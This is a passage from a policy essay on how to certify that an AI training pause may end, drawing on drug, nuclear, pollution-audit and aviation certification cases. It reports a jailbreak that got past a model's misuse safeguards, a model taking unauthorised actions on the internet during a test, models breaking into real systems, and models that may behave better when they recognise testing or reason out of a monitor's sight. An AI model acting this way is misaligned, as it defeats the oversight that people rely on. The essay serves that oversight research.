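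But the pressure to end the pause might not keep rising. A company that has dismissed its researchers and sold its chips has less to gain from resuming and less money for lobbying. A new accident could also bring the public's attention back. The risk of ending the pause too early may therefore be greatest after a few quiet years, while the companies are still rich.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

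Deadlines can hurry a certifier even if nobody lobbies it. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, and in return the agency promises to decide most applications within a set time. This was originally six months for urgent drugs and 12 months for others, later shortened to ten. The FDA can meet a deadline by refusing a drug or asking for more evidence, so in principle it never has to rush an approval.

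In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that after the law took effect, approvals bunched in the weeks just before the deadlines. They also compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, looking for safety problems that emerged once patients were using them.

| Later event | Odds for drugs approved just before a deadline, compared with other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
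|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times as high | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 times as high | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times as high | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are wide because these events are rare. Moving a few drugs from one group to the other could therefore change the results a great deal, and this became the main point of dispute. FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that they could not reproduce the findings from the agency's own records. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn corrected their data and maintained that drugs approved just before a deadline still had more safety problems. Carpenter and other colleagues reported the same pattern in a 2012 study.

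Even a reliable correlation would not prove that haste caused the problems. Doubtful drugs may take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often. But a deadline is also most likely to change the decision in doubtful cases. The police monitors in Springfield declared full compliance two days before the fourth anniversary of the agreement, and an AI certifier with a deadline might feel similar pressure.

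### Presidents and Pakistan's bomb

Sometimes the person who signs the finding is the one who most needs it to be favourable. In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler Amendment, which allowed aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. Pakistan was then the main route for American weapons to the Afghans fighting the Soviet army, and in the late 1980s the United States planned to give it about $4 billion over six years. Ronald Reagan made the certification every year, and George H. W. Bush did so in 1989.

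Their officials knew a good deal about the bomb. In a 1983 paper, since declassified, State Department analysts wrote that there was "unambiguous evidence" of a Pakistani weapons programme. In November 1986 Bob Woodward reported in the Washington Post that Pakistan had enriched uranium to weapons grade and was, according to one source, "two screwdriver turns" from a finished bomb. A few months later Pakistan's president, Zia-ul-Haq, told Time magazine that his country could build one whenever it wished. Richard Barlow, who had tracked the programme for the CIA and then the Pentagon, lost his Pentagon job in 1989 after objecting that officials were misleading Congress about Pakistan's nuclear capabilities.

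The certifications may have been literally true, because a country that keeps the parts of a bomb in separate places arguably does not possess a device. The law's narrow wording was deliberate. In 1984 a Senate committee had approved a stricter condition that would also have required the president to certify that Pakistan was not developing a bomb or acquiring the materials for one. The Reagan administration could not have certified that, and the committee soon adopted the narrower version. In 1988 Reagan reminded Congress that the law covered only possession, and warned that it might become impossible to certify even that with any certainty.

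In October 1990 Bush declined to certify, and most of the aid stopped. Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, so the United States needed Pakistan less. American intelligence had also concluded that Pakistan had made bomb cores that year. The two explanations are hard to separate, but Bush had certified in 1989, months after the last Soviet soldiers left, which suggests that the new evidence mattered too.

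Reagan's government got a favourable answer largely by settling for an easier question. A government that wanted to end an AI pause could do the same without pressuring the certifier, for instance by narrowing what counts as a hidden goal.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 restriction

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models, then lifted the restriction 18 days later. The restriction limited who could use finished models but left Anthropic free to develop new ones, so it was not an AI pause. But as with a pause, somebody had to decide what conditions would end it and whether they had been met.

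On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying system with different safeguards. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about it, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute had separately obtained harmful answers to single questions within hours. After two more days, they could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several harmful steps.

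On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it would need a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One covers emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had previously advised companies that using software remotely did not count as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing partly that it exceeded the department's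 powers.

On June 26 Lutnick allowed a group of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. In a letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for these users. That sentence served as a finding of readiness for lifting part of the restriction. Fable 5 remained unavailable until July 1, the day after Lutnick withdrew the whole order.

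#### What the department wanted

Anthropic did not know at first what would satisfy the department. Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that officials later told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed the government's concerns. This was a sort of exit condition that only the department could interpret.

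In the June 30 letter, Lutnick explained the withdrawal by listing three promises from Anthropic: to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its promises or if circumstances changed.

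Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests to the main one, to block Amazon's technique. The classifier blocked it in more than 99 percent of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. That figure covers only one technique, so it is weak evidence of how well Fable 5 would resist others.

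None of this kept foreign nationals from using the models, although the June 12 order had targeted them. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it remained unclear which changes had satisfied the department on that point. The department may have decided that foreign users were acceptable once the jailbreak no longer worked, but if so, it never published that reasoning.

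#### The testing centre and its boss

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing centre, examined Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", and its wording suggests that this applied to both the old and the new ones. If so, the finding supports lifting the order but also casts doubt on whether the department needed to impose it.

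Anthropic, which benefited from the finding, made it public. Days after the president's June 2 executive order on AI, officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Gizmodo, again relaying the Wall Street Journal, identified National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. On June 26, the day of the partial restoration, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and the White House science director about the reports.

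CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so its researchers were testing safeguards for the same department that would decide whether to lift the order. NIST, the Commerce agency that houses CAISI, describes it as the industry's main point of contact in government, a role Lutnick oversees. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the June 12 letter and had not needed to. When a member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). CAISI also lacked a permanent leader in August, according to *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation’s (CAISI) Lack of Permanent Leadership* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

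CAISI's researchers may well have tested the safeguards honestly and told Lutnick what they found. But if they had disagreed with him, they would have had no obvious way to tell the public. Outsiders learned the verdict but not the standard behind it, as they did with OpenAI's restart two months later. Anthropic has also promised government evaluators early access to its models, help from its technical staff and significant computing power. That should improve the tests, but it will also make the evaluators more dependent on a company they test.

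#### Competing explanations

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the exercise and found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same code. On this account, the order ended because the jailbreak had never been very dangerous. Dozens of cybersecurity experts partly agreed, writing in an open letter that models like these were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, CyberScoop reported.

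Officials blamed the order on Anthropic's response to their concerns. A senior official cited the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, said that Dario Amodei had declined to fix or withdraw Fable 5. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything. The source said that officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. If the officials are right, they wanted cooperation as well as a repair, which would explain why Lutnick's final letter focused on promises.

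Kessler told the House committee that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. Lutnick said on June 30 that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

Some critics think the government mainly wanted control. Alberto argues in *Fable is Back* that the dispute was never about the bug, because Anthropic had to make commitments about every future model while the government kept the power to tighten the rules. The R Street Institute calls the order a form of compulsory approval, which the June 2 executive order had expressly ruled out. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* raises the possibility of retaliation, since the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court, but accepts that the restriction may have been legitimate.

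The Center for AI Safety took the danger more seriously. Anthropic itself had considered Mythos 5 too risky for public release. If people could easily remove the safeguards that separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5, the government had a good reason to step in.

#### Was it too early?

Anthropic had strong reasons to settle quickly. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove points out that open hostility from the government, or the risk of officials switching off its models again, could have disrupted the sale. European politicians were also complaining that Washington could cut off their access overnight.

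Capture by Anthropic is still an unlikely explanation for the department's decision. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March, so the administration had little reason to favour it. But the administration wanted American companies to lead in AI, and keeping a leading American model switched off worked against that goal. Lutnick could have wanted the order to end for this reason, regardless of what CAISI found.

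If Anthropic and the security experts were right about the jailbreak, the 18-day restriction was an unnecessary delay. But if the UK institute's results were a better guide to Fable 5's weaknesses, a classifier aimed at Amazon's technique may not have been enough. Anthropic said on June 30 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. The speed of the decision doesn't show which view is right, because whether 18 days was enough time for a fix depends on how serious the fault was.

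Next time, companies may have helped to write the standard. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which would also help governments decide when to act. Under Anthropic's proposal, a jailbreak would score low on one of four measures if weaker models or other existing tools could already do the same thing. The criterion is sensible, but it is also Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5. *Fable's Return and Fallout* warns that government control over releases could lead to regulatory capture, with only a few models approved for release.

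The administration cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for a broad launch in July, after asking the company to begin with a small group of approved users. In August, the administration reportedly completed its framework for reviewing frontier models. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026).

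## Independent certifiers

The usual remedy for these pressures is to have an independent body issue the finding of readiness. In the invented case, the legislature could move that job from the Preparation Agency to a separate Readiness Board. How much this helps depends on what the board is independent of, since a certifier can be free of some influences but not others.

### The parts of independence

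Whoever appoints the board's members can shape its findings before any work begins. If the agency's director picks them, the director can choose engineers with convenient opinions and won't need to pressure them afterwards.

The body that pays a certifier may not be the one that appoints it. In Oakland, a judge appointed the police monitor and the city paid for his work. Because the city could not dismiss him, he had no financial reason to flatter it, but he did have one to stay in the job. A company that both chooses and pays its auditor has more influence over it, because the company can hire a different auditor the next year.

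Board members with secure salaries still depend on the agency if they see only the files it sends them. Access also tends to come with conditions on whom reviewers may interview and what they may publish.

Someone can usually dismiss the reviewers, too. JASON, the panel that checked the weapons laboratories' work on plutonium, lost its contract with the US Defense Department in 2019. The agency that oversees those laboratories then took over the contract, so JASON survived with help from an organisation whose work it reviews.

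Finally, a certifier who serves a three-year term on the board will need another job afterwards, and the most likely employers are AI companies, safety non-profits and the Preparation Agency itself.

Anyone who wants a particular finding needs only one of these ways to influence the board. Long terms and guaranteed funding would not protect the board if the agency decided what information the board could see.

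### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that changing these arrangements changes what certifiers report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 a court has required the more polluting plants there to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, under rules that looked strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for filing false reports.

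Hardly anyone trusted the results of the pollution audits. Auditors and plants said that a plant could buy an audit report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). A proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

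The researchers ran an experiment with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010. It covered all 473 plants eligible for these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put 233 under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees regardless of the findings. Engineering colleges that did not compete for audit work made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

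Under the old rules, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant complying with a pollution limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new rules cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly under the new rules, when they could not lose the client. This suggests that incentives, rather than the auditors' character, explained the difference.

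A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants also polluted less under the new rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If readings followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the median to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants cut pollution the most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

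Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Higher pay without repeat readings would leave plants free to bribe their auditors, and repeat readings would do less good if plants still chose auditors with a reputation for leniency. Higher pay alone probably does not explain the results, because by their estimate measuring honestly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not measuring, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. The old system already had limits on how long an auditor could keep a client and penalties for lying, but neither did much good while the plant chose the auditor and paid for the report.

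### What carries over to AI

A government could easily copy the payment system by charging AI companies a levy, paying certifiers from it at a fixed rate, and deciding which certifier examines which company. Assigning certifiers by lottery would be harder, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and not many more organisations can evaluate them. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and about 40 audit firms.

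The repeat readings are the hardest part to apply to AI. A second team in Gujarat could measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument and get roughly the right answer, but nobody has an instrument that detects an AI's hidden goals. A second evaluator could usefully repeat the first one's tests and discover that the first had made up results or left out bad ones. But if both used the same inadequate test, both would get the same wrong answer.

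This also makes it risky to pay certifiers a bonus for accuracy. With no true reading to check against, a certifier could earn the bonus only by agreeing with the second evaluator. Both would then have a reason to give the answer they expected from the other, and an evaluator who noticed something new would lose money by reporting it.

Surprise inspections may not work as well for AI either. Plants knew when their ordinary auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, so unannounced repeat visits helped. Even if an inspection surprises an AI company, the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may do this more often than the company believes.

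Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to focus mainly on auditing. Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI, and points out that scientists have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but their training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. Most of the companies' safety claims are also too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. Cotra therefore wants outsiders to run their own experiments and publish as much of the evidence as possible. On this view, a certifier would have to do some research before it had a standard to certify against, which would make it more like a preparation body.

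### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has much better measurements than AI safety, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still certified a dangerous aircraft, the Boeing 737 MAX, after leaving much of the work to Boeing. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it lets some company employees do some of the checks on its behalf. Under an arrangement that began in 2009, Boeing chose, paid and managed these employees. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

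The new aircraft had MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. During development, Boeing made the software about four times as powerful and let it act at low speeds. Key FAA staff did not know about these changes. The sensor failed on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

In 2020 the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives published an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the employees doing certification work who responded, 39 percent had felt undue pressure. But the FAA also made a poor decision. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, and the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

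China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash. Most other countries followed, and the FAA grounded it two days after China. The US grounding lasted 20 months, and the FAA's process for ending it was very different from the original certification. A panel with members from nine foreign aviation authorities, NASA and the FAA examined what had gone wrong and reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Experts from the Air Force, NASA and elsewhere, none of whom had worked on certifying the MAX, reviewed Boeing's redesign. The FAA also took back the job of approving each new aircraft for flight.

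Boeing had been publicly predicting that the MAX would return by the end of 2019. That December, FAA head Steve Dickson told Boeing's chief executive that the timetable was unrealistic and that the company seemed to be pushing the agency to hurry. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020.

Foreign regulators used to accept the FAA's findings with few checks, but this time several did their own. The European Union's agency reviewed the redesign itself, extended its review to other parts of the flight controls, and flew its own tests. It cleared the MAX in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA, and allowed pilots to switch off a false stall warning that had distracted the crews in the crashes. Canada had reached a similar decision a week before the European agency. China did not approve the redesign until December 2021, although its poor trade relations with the United States may explain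 some of the wait.

These regulators could insist on their own reviews because airlines could not fly the MAX in their airspace without permission, so Boeing had to provide the evidence they asked for. AI companies also want to sell abroad, so a foreign government could demand evidence before allowing a new model into its market. The government would have less influence over a company that wanted only to train the model and use it internally.

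The reviewers also had the advantage of knowing from flight recorders what had failed, so they could check whether the redesign fixed it. An AI certifier would have to look for faults that have not yet caused an accident. Even the MAX reviewers found only the kinds of fault they were looking for. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts, which no examination of the flight controls would have revealed. The new arrangement was also partly reversed in September 2025, when the FAA again began letting Boeing approve some individual aircraft, in alternating weeks.

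### Who could certify AI readiness now

Three existing organisations have the skills to examine frontier models. All of them depend on AI companies for access.

| | METR, working at Anthropic | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives it the job | Anthropic | US government | UK government |
| Who pays | Mostly donors | Taxpayers | Taxpayers |
| Who controls the evidence | Anthropic | Companies, mostly by agreement | Companies, by agreement |
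| Who can end the work | Anthropic | Commerce secretary, or a company that withdraws | Ministers, or a company that withdraws |
| Where staff might go next | AI companies, governments, safety groups | AI companies, other agencies | AI companies, universities, safety groups |

CAISI's most obvious problem is that it answers to the Commerce secretary, as it did when it tested Fable 5. Congress could move it out of the Commerce Department and let it publish without permission. It would then be a plausible certifier, at least for American companies.

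The UK institute is further from American politics, and it has published results that embarrassed both a company and itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and it published a report on the incident in August 2026. But its parent department wants AI companies to invest in Britain, and in February 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The institute also cannot make an American company hand over a model.

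Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028. A legally required audit is better than one done at a company's invitation, because the company cannot cancel it after a bad report. But if developers choose and pay the auditors, as companies usually do when a law requires an audit, the arrangement will resemble the old one in Gujarat. An audit can also find that a company followed its own safety policy without showing that the policy is good enough.

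### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR has had more access to the companies than most outsiders. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, based on a pilot study in those two months. METR's later work at Anthropic shows what a capable evaluator can find out when the company sets the terms.

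Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 argues that misalignment in the company's models was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. According to the report, the models probably lacked strong abilities to do harm covertly, and the misaligned behaviour Anthropic knew about would do little damage. Undetected severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely, it says, and if it did exist, Anthropic's monitoring and other safeguards might still prevent a catastrophe.

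Three METR staff, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but made no cuts. The reviewers changed some wording after Anthropic's comments but kept their conclusions.

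The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its assessment methods would detect a higher risk. Some of the examples that they saw, but that Anthropic had withheld from the public, also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did.

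This agreement would be little help to someone deciding whether to end an AI pause. Once training resumed, it would soon produce more capable models, and a finding that today's models are too weak to be dangerous would no longer apply. A certifier would need evidence about the safeguards and the alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues could not vouch for either, so in the terms of the invented case, they could not have signed a finding of readiness.

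#### More access, less to publish

On October 15, Anthropic announced much deeper access for METR. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), six evaluators moved into Anthropic's offices with access comparable to an employee's, and the company gave up its veto over their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace and can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

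The first results, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out on November 5. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing the second conclusion, which was less comfortable for the company.

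METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose that cuts had been made and to describe most of them in general terms. Much of the missing evidence was open to several interpretations, so outsiders had to rely on METR's judgement where they would most have wanted to check it.

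The reviewers could publish everything they wrote in October, when they saw little, but had to leave out much of what they saw in November, when they were shown a great deal. The November arrangement is probably better for getting the right answer but worse for persuading anyone who distrusts METR. Anthropic had a serious reason for the cuts, since publishing ways to speed up AI research during a pause would help anyone violating it. But the company should not be the only judge of what is sensitive. A government official with security clearance, or a panel like JASON, could read both the full and published versions and say whether the cuts change what a reader would conclude.

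Preparing for outside review can also uncover problems that a company's own search missed. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, staff collecting transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

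An earlier review gives some idea of how METR handles a weak argument. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied partly on a staff survey to conclude that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

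METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion in the May, October and November reviews while criticising the evidence or the details. An honest evaluator would do this if the risk was low, but so would one reluctant to offend the company it reviews. The criticisms are better evidence of METR's honesty than the agreements are, because METR risked losing access by making them. A stronger test will be whether METR objects when it thinks the risk is high and Anthropic has a model ready to train.

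### Experts with ties

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, doesn't expect METR to pass that test. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated someone at the client would normally have to withdraw.

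Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. Gyges is right that the comparison makes METR look more independent than it is, because Anthropic could cancel METR's access, whereas a bank cannot send its supervisor away. A legislature could fix this by giving evaluators a right of entry, as Illinois may be starting to do.

The social ties are harder to fix. Most people who understand frontier models well enough to judge them learned to do so at an AI company, in one of a few university groups, or at a non-profit whose donors worry about AI. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, for example, used to work at OpenAI. Excluding everyone with such ties could leave a board whose members need the company to explain its own evidence, which would make the board more dependent on the company.

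These ties can bias certifiers in opposite directions. A former AI company employee with friends there may be too willing to certify, while someone whose salary comes from donors worried about extinction may never be satisfied. A board could include both and have members publish their reasons when they disagree. It could also include people from neighbouring fields, such as statistics, computer security and accident investigation, who can spot a badly designed test without having trained a large model. JASON's physicists played roughly this role for plutonium. The legislature could bar members from working for an AI company for two years after they leave the board and pay them for that time, although this would probably put off some good candidates.

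Publishing the evidence is the other safeguard. Cotra argues that outsiders can tell a competent evaluator from a friendly one only if they can see what the evaluator relied on. Publication would reduce the damage from personal ties, because a biased reading of published results is fairly easy to challenge. After METR's November report, however, outsiders could challenge only the part of the evidence that Anthropic had let them see.

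### Competition among auditors

If companies can choose from several certifiers, they will tend to choose a lenient one. Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, have had this problem for decades because borrowers usually pay for their own ratings. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn reported in 2011 that as a third large agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two established agencies gave higher ratings, and the ratings became worse at predicting defaults. Competition normally gives buyers more of what they want, and the borrowers paying for these ratings wanted high ones.

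AI evaluation could go the same way. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. That pledge is likely to expand the market. Besides METR, Anthropic already uses SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture. It says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The test is reasonable, but Accenture may have trouble passing it. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. A harsh evaluation could hurt that partnership, which is worth far more than the evaluation fee.

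Alaga and Schuett's single auditor would avoid this. But if that auditor made a mistake, it would make it for every company, and no competitor could point it out. The rules in Gujarat offer a way to keep several auditors without letting clients shop among them. The government could license the auditors, assign them to companies and pay them a fixed fee. It could also rotate the assignments, so that each auditor sometimes examined a company that another had already passed.

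### The certifier's own budget

A permanent certifier would have salaries and offices to protect, just as a preparation body does. Even as a separate organisation, it could lean towards delay or haste, depending on the work it expected after the pause.

A certifier's incentives depend on the number of assessments as well as the fee for each. Auditors in Gujarat received a flat fee per audit, and the law had already fixed the number of audits. But a certifier paid for each assessment during a pause would earn more by saying "not yet" and returning in six months. The legislature would do better to pay it a single sum for the whole pause, regardless of what it finds or how often it examines the evidence.

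It would be better still if certifying the pause were a small part of the certifier's work. An institute that also tests medical AI, investigates accidents and checks models already on sale would have plenty to do whether or not training resumed. The UK institute is fairly close to this, although a long pause would leave it with fewer new models to test. Part-time members would also help. JASON's professors, for example, had university jobs to return to, so they had little to lose when a study ended.

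None of this would deal with fear of blame. A separate certifier might need stronger protection from blame than the Preparation Agency would, because people would remember it only for certifying.

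## Published criteria and staggered review

A certifier would find blame easier to bear if it had applied a standard that someone else published years earlier. In the invented case, the legislature could specify what the Readiness Board must find before it certifies, and on what dates it must conduct its reviews.

### Criteria about the danger and criteria about the process

A substantive criterion concerns the danger itself. The rule that the agency's audits must catch nine out of ten hidden goals is substantive, because somebody has to run the audits and the audits could fail. A procedural criterion concerns the arrangements for dealing with the danger, such as whether a regulator exists or has adopted rules. The temporary pause in the Sanders–Casar bill has a procedural criterion, since it ends when the new department has its staff and rules.

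Governments like procedural criteria, such as adopting a set of rules, because they can meet them by their own efforts, whereas no amount of effort guarantees that the audits will ever reach a 90% detection rate. But a government can adopt the rules while the danger is as great as when the pause began, or take years to adopt them after the danger has gone.

### Why publish a criterion in advance

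Without a published standard, a certifier sees the evidence before deciding how much is enough. Suppose the audits catch eight out of ten hidden goals. A board could call that impressive if it is under pressure from industry, or alarming if it fears blame. If the law has required nine since the first year, a board that certifies at eight or refuses at ten has to explain why.

Medical research offers some evidence that publishing criteria in advance matters. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large trials of treatments for heart disease funded by one US government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a benefit. Of the 25 published later, only two did. Around 2000, researchers began to register publicly, before each trial started, which result would count as success. A team whose drug had failed to prevent heart attacks could no longer quietly report that it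 had improved something else. Other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

Registration also works only if somebody compares what researchers said they would measure with what they reported. Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials published in five leading medical journals in late 2015 and found that only nine had correctly reported the outcomes specified in advance.

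Publishing a criterion has drawbacks, too. Drafters will prefer things they can count, which may not be the dangerous ones. A criterion can also become outdated as knowledge advances. One written a few years ago might have relied on monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but OpenAI's Astra can do much more of its reasoning without writing it down.

People also exploit the exact wording of a published rule. Suppose the agency's audits catch only 70 percent of hidden goals. By luck, they would still catch at least nine out of ten in about 15 percent of tests. If the law lets the agency try again with ten new models each time, it has a 48 percent chance of passing at least once in four attempts. An agency that wanted to stay open could also use repeated tests to produce a failure. Audits that catch 95 percent of hidden goals pass a single test about 91 percent of the time but pass four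 in a row only about 70 percent of the time, so a director could keep ordering "confirmation" until one test failed.

The legislature could deal with both tricks by fixing the number of attempts and using 100 models, with a pass mark of 90. The weaker audits would then almost never pass, and the stronger ones would pass about 99 percent of the time. This assumes that the 100 models hide their goals in different ways. If one team trained them all with the same recipe, the test would be closer to a single trial than to 100 independent ones.

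### What anyone can measure about alignment

Substantive criteria are hardest to write for alignment. Barnett and Scher think the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for solving its known problems with confidence, and they expect there are more problems that nobody has found. Hahn asks how much interpretability would be enough, but researchers have no agreed unit for measuring it.

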